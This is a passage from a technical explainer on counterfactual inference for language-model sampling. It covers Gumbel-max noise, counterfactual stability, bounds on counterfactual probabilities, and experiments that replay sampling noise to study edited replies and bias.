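The cancellation works only if the prompt and the noise are independent. Simmons assumes that the person who writes the prompt cannot see the random numbers and that the source of the random numbers has no access to the prompt. An experimenter could still break the independence by running each prompt many times and saving only the replies that looked good, because the noise values in the saved runs would then depend on the prompt.

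### Temperature and discarded tokens

Sampling settings such as temperature and top-k don't add randomness, because the same logits and settings always give the same probabilities. For example, the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. Top-k sampling with k = 2 drops the last token and rescales the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27.

Ravfogel and colleagues count such steps as part of the forward pass, as long as the program then samples in the ordinary way. We can do the same and let $D_i$ be the distribution after all the adjustments. The function $f_D$ must apply them in the same order as the program, because the order can change the result. At temperature 1, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps two of the three tokens. If the program first raises the temperature to 2, the top two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.81, so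 top-p sampling keeps the third as well.

Methods that compare whole sequences before choosing one, such as beam search, fit this pattern less easily, and Simmons leaves them aside. Beckers treats a model with a different temperature as effectively a different model, because its distributions differ. On this view, asking what the model would have written at a lower temperature means asking about a change in $f_D$ with the prompt unchanged.

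### Two places for the probability

A coin toss can have two different causal models. The first only assigns heads a probability of one half. In the second, which Simmons uses, the coin is in either a heads-causing or a tails-causing state before the toss, each with probability one half, and that state determines how it lands. Both models predict the same frequency of heads, but they differ in whether the probability belongs to the result or to a hidden state that precedes it.

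The same choice arises for each token. Beckers leaves the probability on the token itself, as $P(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$. The joint distribution then follows from the Markov factorisation, which multiplies together the probability of each variable given its parents:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(v_j \mid pa_j)$$

For the tokens after the prompt, this is again the multiplication rule for replies. In a graph that contains only tokens, the rule imposes no restriction, because every token has all the earlier ones as parents and any joint distribution factorises that way. In the graph with $D_i$, the rule requires that once we know the next-token distribution, the text gives no further help in predicting which token the sampler will pick.

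The alternative is to move the probability onto the noise variables. Each token then follows from an equation, $T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$, and the noise values that lead to a token must have the right total probability. When $D_i = d_i$,

$$P(t \mid s_{i-1}) = \sum_{u \,:\, f_T(d_i, u) = t} P(u)$$

For continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum. Chatzi and colleagues point out that a function and noise distribution satisfying this condition always exist. If we know the noise values from a run, we can compute a reply to any other prompt without sampling again. We start from the new prompt and repeat $S'_i = S'_{i-1} \circ f_T(f_D(S'_{i-1}), u_i)$ until the text ends.

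Noise variables can contain a great deal of information. In their most general form, each noise value amounts to a lookup table that lists an outcome for every possible setting of the parents. Beckers (2025) discusses this form in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* under the name "response variables". With two prompts and two tokens, there are four possible tables: the token can be 0 on both prompts, 1 on both, or 0 on one and 1 on the other, in either direction. With two prompts and three tokens there are nine, and with $m$ possible texts and $n$ tokens there are $n^m$. If we know which table was in force at a given step, we can answer every counterfactual question about that step.

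### What each version requires

The version with noise variables requires noise that is independent across steps. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each equally likely to be "Heads" or "Tails" regardless of what came before. The multiplication rule gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of one quarter. If the sampler used the same random number at both steps, the model would write "Heads Heads" half the time and "Tails Tails" the other half. The probabilities of the pairs would then be wrong, even though each token would still have the right probability.

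The version with probabilities on the tokens must rule out the same failure, so it requires that no two variables share a cause that the model leaves out. Beckers gives an example from pool, in which a cue ball hits two others and each may roll into a pocket. If the model includes only the fact that they collided, seeing the left ball drop still changes the probability that the right one will, and the Markov factorisation fails. The factorisation holds if the model includes the cue ball's exact momentum.

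For counterfactuals, Beckers adds a stronger requirement, causal completeness, which says that the model must include even causes that affect only one variable, since these could also affect what would have happened. A random number that the computer uses to pick a single token seems to be such a cause, so Beckers needs a separate argument for leaving it out.

Some probabilities must also be nonzero. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that every token has a positive probability. Softmax guarantees this as long as the logits are finite, but top-k and top-p sampling do not, so Ravfogel and colleagues suggest giving each discarded token a large negative logit instead of removing it. Beckers's definition of the version with noise variables requires every noise value to have a positive probability. Under any noise model, the observed reply must have had a positive probability on the original prompt,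 because the calculation divides by that probability.

### Replies of any length

Chatzi and colleagues cap the reply at $K$ tokens, and Beckers pads every text to a fixed length with empty tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. These strings can be arbitrarily long, so their causal model needs infinitely many variables. They treat a text as an infinite sequence in which every symbol after the first end token is also an end token.

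An infinite set of equations may not determine a unique result. Suppose each symbol in an endless sequence of zeros and ones copies the next one. We cannot compute any symbol first, and a sequence of all zeros and a sequence of all ones both satisfy the equations. Ravfogel and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a well-founded order, which means that no chain of causes goes back forever. Text written from left to right meets this requirement, since the thousandth token has only 999 tokens before it. Given the noise, we can compute the tokens in order and get exactly one text.

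Programs in use have a maximum length, so the finite model is enough for questions about them. Ravfogel and colleagues' other extension matters more in practice. It includes the network's parameters among the endogenous variables, with fixed values, so editing the network counts as an intervention in the same graph, just as changing the prompt does.

### One set of probabilities, several counterfactuals

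Inverse-transform sampling is a standard way to draw from a list of probabilities. The program puts the tokens in a fixed order and gives each one a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the token's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The order doesn't affect how often each token is picked.

It can make all the difference to a counterfactual. Beckers takes a small example from work by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, with three possible tokens, 0, 1 and 2. Two of its prompts give these probabilities:

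| Token | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model outputs token 1 on the original prompt. Token 1 is impossible on the other prompt, so the model would have output 0 or 2 there. What is the probability that it would have output 0?

We calculate the answers for inverse-transform sampling in the next table from Beckers's probabilities. For each one, we find the random numbers that give token 1 on the original prompt, then the share of them that gives token 0 on the other prompt.

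| Order of tokens | Token 1 on the original prompt | Token 0 on the other prompt | Overlap | Chance of token 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 / 0.4 = 0 |

The other three orders are the reverses of these three and give the same answers. Values in between are also possible. Suppose the sampler first tosses a biased coin, which is part of the noise, and uses the second order in the table with probability $w$ and the third otherwise. The chance of token 0 is then $w$. So the token probabilities in this example are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1, including the 0.35 that Beckers reports for the Gumbel-max model and the 0.4 for the nondeterministic model.

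In causal inference terms, the counterfactual is not identifiable from the output probabilities. Renumbering the vocabulary would leave the probability of every reply unchanged, but a counterfactual token that was certain to be 0 under the old numbering could be certain to be 2 under the new one. Running the model more often cannot determine the counterfactual, because both numberings produce the same frequencies. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both accept this, so they specify the sampler's mechanism as well as the probabilities.

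### How far the probabilities narrow the answer

The probabilities sometimes exclude part of the range. Suppose a model can reply only 0 or 1, and replies 1 with probability $p$ on the original prompt and $q$ on the other. We observe a 1 on the original prompt and ask how likely it is that the model would have replied 0 to the other. This quantity is called the probability of necessity, as Oberst and Sontag (2019) note in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

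Consider the noise values that give 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Their total probability can be neither more than $p$ nor more than $1-q$. It also has to be at least $p-q$, because noise values with a total probability of $p$ give 1 on the original prompt, and at most $q$ of that can still give 1 on the other. Dividing by $p$, the probability of what we observed, gives

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p-q)}{p} \;\le\; P(0 \text{ on the other prompt} \mid 1 \text{ observed}) \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1-q)}{p}$$

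For example, if $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.3, the answer lies between 0.625 and 0.875. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds of this kind and show that they are sharp, meaning that the same information can't give a narrower range. The general formulas in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) also contain terms that depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. Those terms never narrow the range when the cause is a root, as a prompt is.

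In the toy model with the die, the probability of "No" was two thirds on the first prompt and one third on the second. The bounds on the probability that an observed "No" on the first prompt would have been "Yes" on the second are therefore one half and one. The original rule for reading the die gave one half. If the model instead wrote "Yes" on the second prompt for a 1, 2, 3 or 4, the probabilities of "Yes" would be the same, but every "No" on the first prompt would have been a "Yes" on the second.

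For two outcomes with $p$ smaller than $q$, Beckers also concludes that the counterfactual probabilities are "entirely unbounded". This is too strong. Beckers gets a counterfactual probability of 1 by giving probability $p$ to the noise value that makes the reply 1 on the original prompt only, and $q$ to the one that makes it 1 on the other prompt only, which requires $p + q$ to be at most 1. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, the sum is 1.4, and the counterfactual probability can only range from 0 to one third. The whole range from 0 to 1 is possible only when $p$ is at most $q$ and $p + q$ is at most 1. Beckers's main point still holds, since the two bounds meet only if at least one of the prompts makes the reply certain.

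An extra assumption called monotonicity can reduce the range to a single value, its lower bound. The assumption is that a prompt that makes 1 more likely overall never turns an individual 1 into a 0. Inverse-transform sampling with two tokens satisfies this whichever token comes first, so token order matters only with three or more tokens. Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity plausible but untestable. The version of the die that turned every "No" into a "Yes" violates it, and nobody could detect this from a record of the replies.

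For longer replies, independent noise at each step narrows the range further. Ignoring the end token, suppose the original reply had two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 1, and a different pair has probabilities 1 and 0.5 on the other prompt. Each pair has probability 0.5. If we knew only that, the probability that the second pair would have replaced the first could be as high as 1. But at each step, the noise values that give the original token on the original prompt and the new token on the other prompt have a total probability of at most 0.5. Because the noise is independent, the limit for both steps together is 0.25. Dividing by the original reply's probability of 0.5 shows that the second pair would have replaced the first with probability at most 0.5. A graph with a variable for each token therefore gives a narrower range than one that treats the reply as a single variable.

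That still leaves a wide choice of mechanisms, and some of them give odd results. Oberst and Sontag describe a system with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. An intervention changes them to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If a sampler takes the outcomes in numerical order, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number would produce outcome 3 after the intervention. Outcome 3 would therefore have replaced outcome 2, although the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. If the sampler puts outcome 4 before outcome 3, the same number would produce outcome 4, whose probability rose. No data could be used to determine which order is the true one, so Oberst and Sontag propose to exclude the first kind of result by assumption, and use Gumbel noise to do it.

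## Fixing the randomness with Gumbel noise

Oberst and Sontag avoid the arbitrary token order of inverse-transform sampling by giving every token its own random number. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues use the same method for language models.

### The Gumbel-max trick

At each step, the sampler draws a separate noise value $G_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It adds this value to the log of the token's probability $p_t$ and picks the token with the largest sum:

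$$T = \arg\max_{t \in V}\,(\log p_t + G_t), \qquad P(G_t \le x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$$

The formula on the right defines the standard Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest value in a sample. To generate a Gumbel value, a program can take a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log r)$. At temperature 1, the sampler can use logits instead of log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

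If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and their noise values are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the sums are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.5. The sampler picks the second token, which has the largest sum, even though the first is the most likely. The same logits and noise always give the same token.

### The same rule as a race

The proof that this rule picks each token with the right probability is easier if we turn the sums into waiting times. Let $E_t = e^{-G_t}$. By the definition of the Gumbel distribution, $P(E_t > x) = e^{-x}$, so $E_t$ is an exponential waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing by the token's probability gives $W_t = E_t/p_t$. Since $-\log W_t = \log p_t + G_t$, the token with the largest sum has the shortest waiting time.

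The tokens are therefore in a race, and likelier tokens tend to finish sooner. The chance that token $t$ is still running at time $x$ is $e^{-p_t x}$. For $t$ to win at time $x$, it has to finish then while all the others are still running, so

$$P(T = t) = \int_0^\infty p_t e^{-p_t x} \prod_{t' \ne t} e^{-p_{t'} x}\,dx = \int_0^\infty p_t e^{-x}\,dx = p_t$$

The exponents add up to $-x$ because the probabilities add up to one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the result by integrating over the Gumbel values, and a substitution near the end turns the noise into the same exponential times.

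Two facts about the race make counterfactuals easy to calculate. First, the winning time, $M$, has density $e^{-x}$ whichever token wins, so $M$ is independent of which token wins. Second, exponential waiting times are memoryless, so if a token is still running at time $M$, its remaining time has the same distribution as if it had just started.

### Counterfactual stability

Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities from $p_t$ to $p'_t$ while the noise stays the same. Each waiting time then changes from $E_t/p_t$ to $E_t/p'_t$, so a token whose probability doubles finishes in half the time.

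Let $o$ be the token we observed and $T'$ the token on the new prompt. Oberst and Sontag call a causal model counterfactually stable if, for every other token $t$,

$$\frac{p'_o}{p_o} \ge \frac{p'_t}{p_t} \quad \text{implies} \quad P(T' = t \mid T = o) = 0$$

In words, $t$ can replace $o$ only if the probability of $t$ grew by a larger factor than the probability of $o$, or shrank by a smaller one. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this because $o$ finished before $t$ in the original race. If the change multiplies $o$'s speed by at least as large a factor as $t$'s, $t$ can't overtake it.

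In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the vocabulary has two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the sampler picks A. An intervention then changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. Because A has become more likely and B less likely, the counterfactual token must be A. In a fresh run, the sampler would still pick B 30 per cent of the time.

If the probabilities had instead moved to 0.5 and 0.5, B could overtake A. A's time is $M$ in the original race and $1.2M$ in the new one. B's original time is $M + R$, where $R$ is its remaining time when A finishes, and its new time is $0.8(M + R)$, so B wins the new race if $R$ is less than $M/2$. B's rate is 0.4, so for a given $M$, A still wins with probability $e^{-0.2M}$. Averaged over $M$, this probability is 1/1.2, or 5/6, whereas a fresh run would give A only half the time.

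The same reasoning gives a general formula. Token $o$ wins both races if every other token's $E_t$ is larger than both $E_o\,p_t/p_o$ and $E_o\,p'_t/p'_o$. Integrating over $E_o$ and dividing by $p_o$ gives

$$P(T' = o \mid T = o) = \frac{1}{p_o \sum_{t} \max\!\left(p_t/p_o,\; p'_t/p'_o\right)}$$

In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, one ordering turns outcome 2 into outcome 3, even though outcome 3 has become less likely. Under the Gumbel-max model, outcome 2 stays the same with probability 0.77 and otherwise becomes outcome 4, the only outcome whose probability rose.

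With two tokens, every stable model gives the same counterfactual probability. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability then implies monotonicity, which fixes this probability at its lower bound. In the example, the chance that A becomes B is therefore (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or 1/6. The choice of the Gumbel distribution matters only with three or more tokens.

### The three-token example

Beckers uses an example with three tokens. Under the original prompt, tokens 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model writes token 1. The new prompt changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. We want the counterfactual probability of token 0.

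Token 1 finished at time $M$, while tokens 0 and 2 were still running. On the new prompt, token 0's waiting time is multiplied by $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ and token 2's by $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, so the time $M$ they had already waited becomes $0.75M$ for token 0 and $0.5M$ for token 2. After that, their remaining times are exponential with rates 0.4 and 0.6, as in a fresh race on the new prompt. Token 2 effectively has a head start of $0.25M$.

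Token 0 can win only if token 2 does not finish during the head start. The chance of that is $e^{-0.6 \times 0.25M}$, which averages 1/1.15. If token 2 is still running, the two are in an ordinary race, which token 0 wins with probability 0.4. The answer is

$$\frac{1}{1.15} \times 0.4 \approx 0.35$$

and token 2 gets the remaining 0.65.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, constructed this example to show that the Gumbel-max model can be unintuitive. They argue that the observation favours neither token 0 nor token 2, since both were equally likely on the original prompt and neither appeared, so the answer should stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Beckers agrees and calls the shift towards token 2 a bias that the observation doesn't support.

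In the Gumbel-max model, observing token 1 tells us that both other tokens were still running when it finished. The shift also balances out over all possible observations. If the model had written token 0 on the original prompt, it would have written 0 on the other with probability 0.87, and if it had written token 2, it would always have written 2 on the other. Weighting the probabilities of token 0 by how often each token occurs on the original prompt gives 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.4, which is the right overall probability. The objection is therefore to using a race as the mechanism, since other mechanisms also give the right overall probabilities, and for some of them the answer is exactly 0.4.

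### Replaying stored noise

Chatzi and colleagues record the noise while the model writes. Storing every noise value would take a lot of memory, since a 500-token reply with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens uses 50 million of them. But a computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same internal state, so the program only has to save that state at each step. Chatzi and colleagues say this takes about 16 integers in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The 500-token reply would therefore need about 8,000 integers.

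To find out how a reply would have continued if its text up to step $i$ had been different, the program does the following:

1. It replaces the text up to step $i$ with the altered version.
2. At each later step $j$, it restores the generator to the state saved for step $j$ and regenerates the Gumbel values.
3. It runs the network on the altered text to get the new probabilities.
4. It adds the noise to their logarithms, appends the token with the largest sum and moves on to the next step, until it reaches the end token or the length limit.

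This gives a single counterfactual text. If a run on the two-token example produced A, replaying its noise with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 always gives the same token, which may be A or B. The figure of 5/6 is the share of runs producing A that would still give A when replayed.

Reusing the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough when the change comes partway through a reply. If the program feeds in the first five tokens and restarts from the seed, it picks the sixth token with the noise from step 1 instead of step 6. If it generates the whole reply again, each step gets the same noise as before. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) uses a common seed to give different language models the same noise on the same prompt. The models need a shared vocabulary because each noise value belongs to a particular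 token.

### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody recorded. They draw noise values at random from those that would have produced it, a procedure known as hindsight sampling. At each position of the original text, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the original network on the text so far to get the logits $\ell_t$.
2. It draws the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_t e^{\ell_t}$, and assigns it to the token that appears in the text.
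3. For every other token, it draws a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and truncated at the winning sum, so that no other token can win.
4. It subtracts the logits from the sums, which leaves the noise.

The program then generates a new text with the altered network, using the noise inferred for each position. If the new text is longer than the original, the program draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

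In terms of the race, the second step draws the winning time, and the third gives every other token a later time. We can handle each position separately because the text determines all the logits, and once we know those, the noise at each position is independent of the noise at the others.

In the two-token example, A was observed when the probabilities were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose the program draws 0.9 for A's time and 0.3 for B's remaining time, so B would have finished at 1.2. If the probabilities change to 0.5 each, the times become 1.08 for A and 0.96 for B, and the counterfactual token is B. If the program had drawn a remaining time of 0.6 for B, B's new time would have been 1.2 and the token would have stayed A. Over many draws, A stays five times out of six. Each run of hindsight sampling thus gives one sample from a distribution of counterfactual texts.

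The two methods need different kinds of access. Chatzi and colleagues have to control the sampler while it generates the original reply, so they can't apply their method to an earlier reply unless somebody saved the random number generator's states. Ravfogel and colleagues need only the text, the network that produced it and the sampling settings, but they have to assume that the original sampler worked like a Gumbel-max sampler. Both methods need the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step and a way to apply chosen noise to them. Beckers points out that this excludes the most popular commercial models, whose code is not public.

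### When the words move

Both methods match noise to text by token position, so an extra word in the altered text puts the noise out of line with the words that follow. Suppose the original reply begins "My favorite color is blue" and we change its opening to "My absolute". The next token is the third, which was "color" in the original reply because the noise at that step gave "color" the largest sum. But "color" is very unlikely after "My absolute", and the noise that produced "favorite" belongs to step 2, which has already passed.

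Stability still holds at the third step, but it now favors keeping "color". From there on, the sampler pairs each distribution with noise from a different point in the sentence, so the result may be little closer to the original than an ordinary run. If we know where the extra word is, we could shift the noise along by one step, though neither algorithm does this. The right alignment is harder to define when the model itself rephrases a sentence halfway through.

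Chatzi and colleagues number the steps from the start of the reply, so a longer prompt does not cause this problem. It would if they numbered the steps from the start of the prompt.

Even when the words line up, stability at every token doesn't make the whole reply stable. Consider a model that writes two-word replies:

| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" as the first word | 0.5 | 0.4 |
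| "Green" as the first word | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "sea" after "Blue" | 0.5 | 1 |
| "sea" after "Green" | 0 | 0.3 |

The only other possible second word is "sky". Suppose the model wrote "Blue sea". The probability of that reply rises from 0.25 to 0.4 on the new prompt, while the probability of "Green sky" falls from 0.5 to 0.42. The definition of stability, applied to whole replies, would forbid a change from "Blue sea" to "Green sky". With the same noise at each step, "Blue" becomes "Green" with probability 0.2, and "sea" then becomes "sky" with probability 0.4. The forbidden change therefore has probability 0.08.

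### Why Gumbel noise?

The main argument for the Gumbel-max model is stability. Ravfogel and colleagues add another from the theory of choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option a person considers has a fixed value plus a random fluctuation, and the person picks the option with the largest total. Researchers still use models of this kind to infer preferences from people's choices. A Gumbel-max sampler works the same way, with the logits as the fixed values.

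Thurstone used normally distributed fluctuations, which do not produce softmax probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 1977 theorem by John Yellott to show that only Gumbel noise produces them when there are more than two options and the fluctuations are independent and come from one distribution. So if we accept Thurstone's picture and the softmax probabilities, we must also accept the Gumbel-max model and its counterfactuals.

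The theorem gives us no reason to accept Thurstone's picture. Inverse-transform sampling also produces softmax probabilities, using one random number and without comparing sums. Ravfogel and colleagues call their use of Thurstone "an appeal to precedent" and say that choosing a single counterfactual distribution needs some justification. They recommend the Gumbel-max model as a natural first step because it is simple, well understood and insensitive to the order of the tokens. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that PyTorch's default sampler already implements it.

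### Many stable models

Oberst and Sontag left open whether the Gumbel-max model is the only stable one. Haugh and Singal (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that it is not. They studied questions a court might ask, such as how likely it is that a patient who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had not refused to pay for scans. They searched over all the causal models that fit the known probabilities and calculated the lowest and highest possible answers. They argue that anyone who wants stability should likewise consider every stable model.

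In the three-token example, models that satisfy stability can give very different counterfactual probabilities. Two of the token orders for inverse-transform sampling satisfy stability for this pair of prompts, yet one gives token 0 a counterfactual probability of 0.25 and the other gives it 1. A sampler that chooses between these orders at random can produce any value in between, so the Gumbel-max answer of 0.35 is only one of many that stability allows.

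The value cannot be below 0.25. Token 2's probability doubles on the new prompt and token 0's rises by only a third, so a stable model never changes token 2 to token 0. Token 0 has probability 0.4 on the new prompt, and runs that originally gave token 0 can account for at most 0.3 of it. The other 0.1 must come from runs that gave token 1, and 0.1/0.4 is 0.25. Lally and colleagues report a range from 0 to 1 even with stability, but they impose it only on the observed token.

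Lally and colleagues also measured how much stability narrows the range. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly acts and each action has an uncertain result. In five simulated settings, including the treatment of sepsis and the control of an aircraft, stability reduced the average width of the range by at most 0.008. In the most uncertain setting, the width fell from 0.646 to 0.638. These averages leave out results that a model rules out completely. Stability works by ruling out results, so the averages probably understate its effect. Still, they suggest that when the Gumbel-max model gives a precise answer, most of the precision comes from the choice of Gumbel noise.

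To narrow the range further, Lally and colleagues add an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. Observing an outcome must not lower its counterfactual probability, and must not raise the probability of an outcome that was possible but did not occur. In the three-token example, the probability of token 0 can then be at most 0.4, and the probability of token 2 at most 0.6. The two must add up to one, so they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model violates the assumption because it gives token 2 a probability of 0.65.

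The choice of model can affect decisions. In the sepsis simulation, Lally and colleagues compared a treatment policy chosen with the Gumbel-max model and one chosen to do well under every model they allowed. Under the least favourable model, the Gumbel-max policy scored −85 on average and the other scored 1,660. This comparison favours the second policy by design, but it shows how much the first relied on an assumption that no data could confirm. When they used the Gumbel-max model only to predict a policy's average reward, it was accurate, as any model with the right overall probabilities should be. A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. With a language model we can compute the probabilities directly, so only the uncertainty about the mechanism remains.

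We can also choose the mechanism for a particular purpose. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) replaces the list of Gumbel values with a square table that has a row and a column for every outcome. According to Haugh and Singal, the paper's method picks the mechanism that gives the least variable estimate of the counterfactual quantity. Low variability is a good reason to prefer a mechanism if we want efficient estimates, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism produced the original outcome.

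### When stability fails or gets in the way

Chatzi and colleagues warn that top-k and top-p sampling can break stability. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler keeps only the top two and picks B. On a new prompt the probabilities are 0.38, 0.3 and 0.32, so the sampler discards B. With the same noise, A replaces B about 36 per cent of the time, even though A became less likely and B's probability did not change.

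Whether this counts as a failure depends on which probabilities we use. The network's distribution gives B the same probability on both prompts, so the switch to A violates stability. If we instead use the distribution after the sampler has discarded the unlikely tokens, B's probability falls from 0.375 to zero, and we should expect a switch. The Gumbel-max model is always stable with respect to this second distribution, so Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the problem by counting top-k sampling as part of the forward pass.

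Haugh and Singal raise a different objection, that stability can allow the kind of result it was meant to exclude. In one example, a patient's outcome without treatment is "bad", "better" or "best" with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With treatment, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know the treatment never makes anybody worse off. Stability still permits "bad" as this patient's counterfactual outcome with treatment, because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell. By the race calculation, the Gumbel-max model gives "bad" a probability of about 6 per cent. Most tokens have no such order from worse to better, so the objection matters less for ordinary text. But it would apply to a model that grades essays from 1 to 5, if we knew that a change of prompt could only raise the grade.

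Chatzi and colleagues cite this example in their discussion of limitations. They call stability "somewhat an appealing property", accept that whether it is appropriate depends on the application, and suggest testing other stable mechanisms. They also ran experiments with a sampler that does not satisfy stability.

A bias towards the original reply is useful for some purposes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues want to compare language models without luck favouring one of them, and shared noise makes two similar models likely to give the same answer. The same bias hinders a search for a prompt that would have changed the answer. In the two-token example, B's chance after an observed A is only one in six, even when the new prompt makes the two tokens equally likely. Beckers therefore treats stability as an optional restriction, which can be added without noise variables when a task calls for it.

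## Experiments that hold the sampling noise fixed

If two runs share their sampling noise and differ in one respect, they tend to produce similar texts. Chatzi and colleagues used shared noise to study changes to a single token, Ravfogel and colleagues to study changes to the network, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues to compare language models. All three groups describe their work in terms of counterfactuals, but some of their questions can be answered with correlated samples alone.

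The average difference between paired runs equals the difference between the two averages, however we pair the runs. Fresh noise would therefore give the same average difference in the long run, and sharing the noise only reduces the number of runs needed to estimate it. But the fraction of individual replies that would have changed depends on the pairing. Unlike questions about averages, questions about individual replies therefore need a causal model of the sampler.

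### Replacing one token

Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a public collection of chats and had two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, answer them briefly. They altered each answer twice, once by replacing a random token in the first half and once by replacing one in the second. The new token was one the model might plausibly have written there. The model then rewrote everything after it, either with fresh noise or with the noise from the original run.

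They compared the old and new endings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, scaled to the length of the texts. Each average covered 4,000 altered answers. For both models, endings generated with replayed noise were closer to the originals than those generated with fresh noise. This was true whether the sampler used the full distribution at various temperatures, top-p or top-k, even though top-p and top-k can break stability. Llama's new endings were closer to its originals than Ministral's were to its own, whether the noise was replayed or fresh.

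Almost any way of sharing noise should produce this result, because the same noise will usually pick the same token where the replaced token barely changes the next-token distribution. The experiment shows that replay keeps texts similar, but it can't establish that the replayed ending is what the model *would* have written, because there is no independent record to check it against.

An appendix reports the same test on Llama with inverse-transform sampling, which lacks stability. Replay still beat fresh noise, but by less than with Gumbel noise. To see why, suppose ten tokens each have probability 0.1, and an edit moves 0.05 of probability from the first token to the last. With fresh noise, the two runs pick different tokens 90 per cent of the time. With inverse-transform sampling, the segments of the eight tokens in between all shift by 0.05, so the picks differ 45 per cent of the time.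 With Gumbel noise, they differ about 9 per cent of the time. The distance between an answer and its "counterfactual" thus depends on the sampler as well as on the language model.

### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

The best-known example from the same paper is a story that Llama wrote at temperature 0.9. Captain Lyra spends years looking for the Golden Isle, which grants a wish to whoever finds it. When she touches the treasure there, the island fades, and she sails off in regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest.

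With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original within a few words and became one about a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, the second sentence was identical to the original, and the first difference appeared in the third. The plot then changed too. Maeve wishes for the return of her lost love, Eamon, and the story ends with a kiss.

Other small changes had effects of very different sizes. Renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeated Lyra, and changing "sea" to "blue" led to her reunion with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" left the story unchanged until its last few words, where the captain is "lost at sea" instead of haunted by what might have been. The deletion did not misalign the noise, because the replay resumes with the noise recorded for the first token after the altered sentence.

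Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes. That seems right, but we can't tell from the stories whether the name Maeve makes happy endings more likely. To find out, we would generate many stories with each name, using fresh noise for each story, and count the happy endings. Replaying the original noise shows only how this one story would have gone with the other name.

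### Changing the sex or race of fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census data on 50 fictional people. Llama produced 45, 34 and 48 people, and Ministral produced 72, 42 and 44. After removing people with an income of exactly zero from Llama's lists, they had 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

Each record listed age and sex first, then citizenship, race, ethnicity and family details, and finally occupation, income and education. Because the model writes from left to right, changing a person's sex can affect their occupation but not their age. To measure the total effect of sex on income, the researchers changed the sex and had the model rewrite everything after it with the original noise. To measure the direct effect, they also kept the original marital status, occupation and other entries before income,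 and had the model rewrite only from income onwards.

In Llama's data, most men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. Comparing the groups' medians would not have shown this, because men and women had the same median income in the original lists. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect.

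In Ministral's data, American Indian, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian people would on average have had more education if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their jobs would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities. The data cover 158 people in six racial categories, so some of these averages are probably based on very few people.

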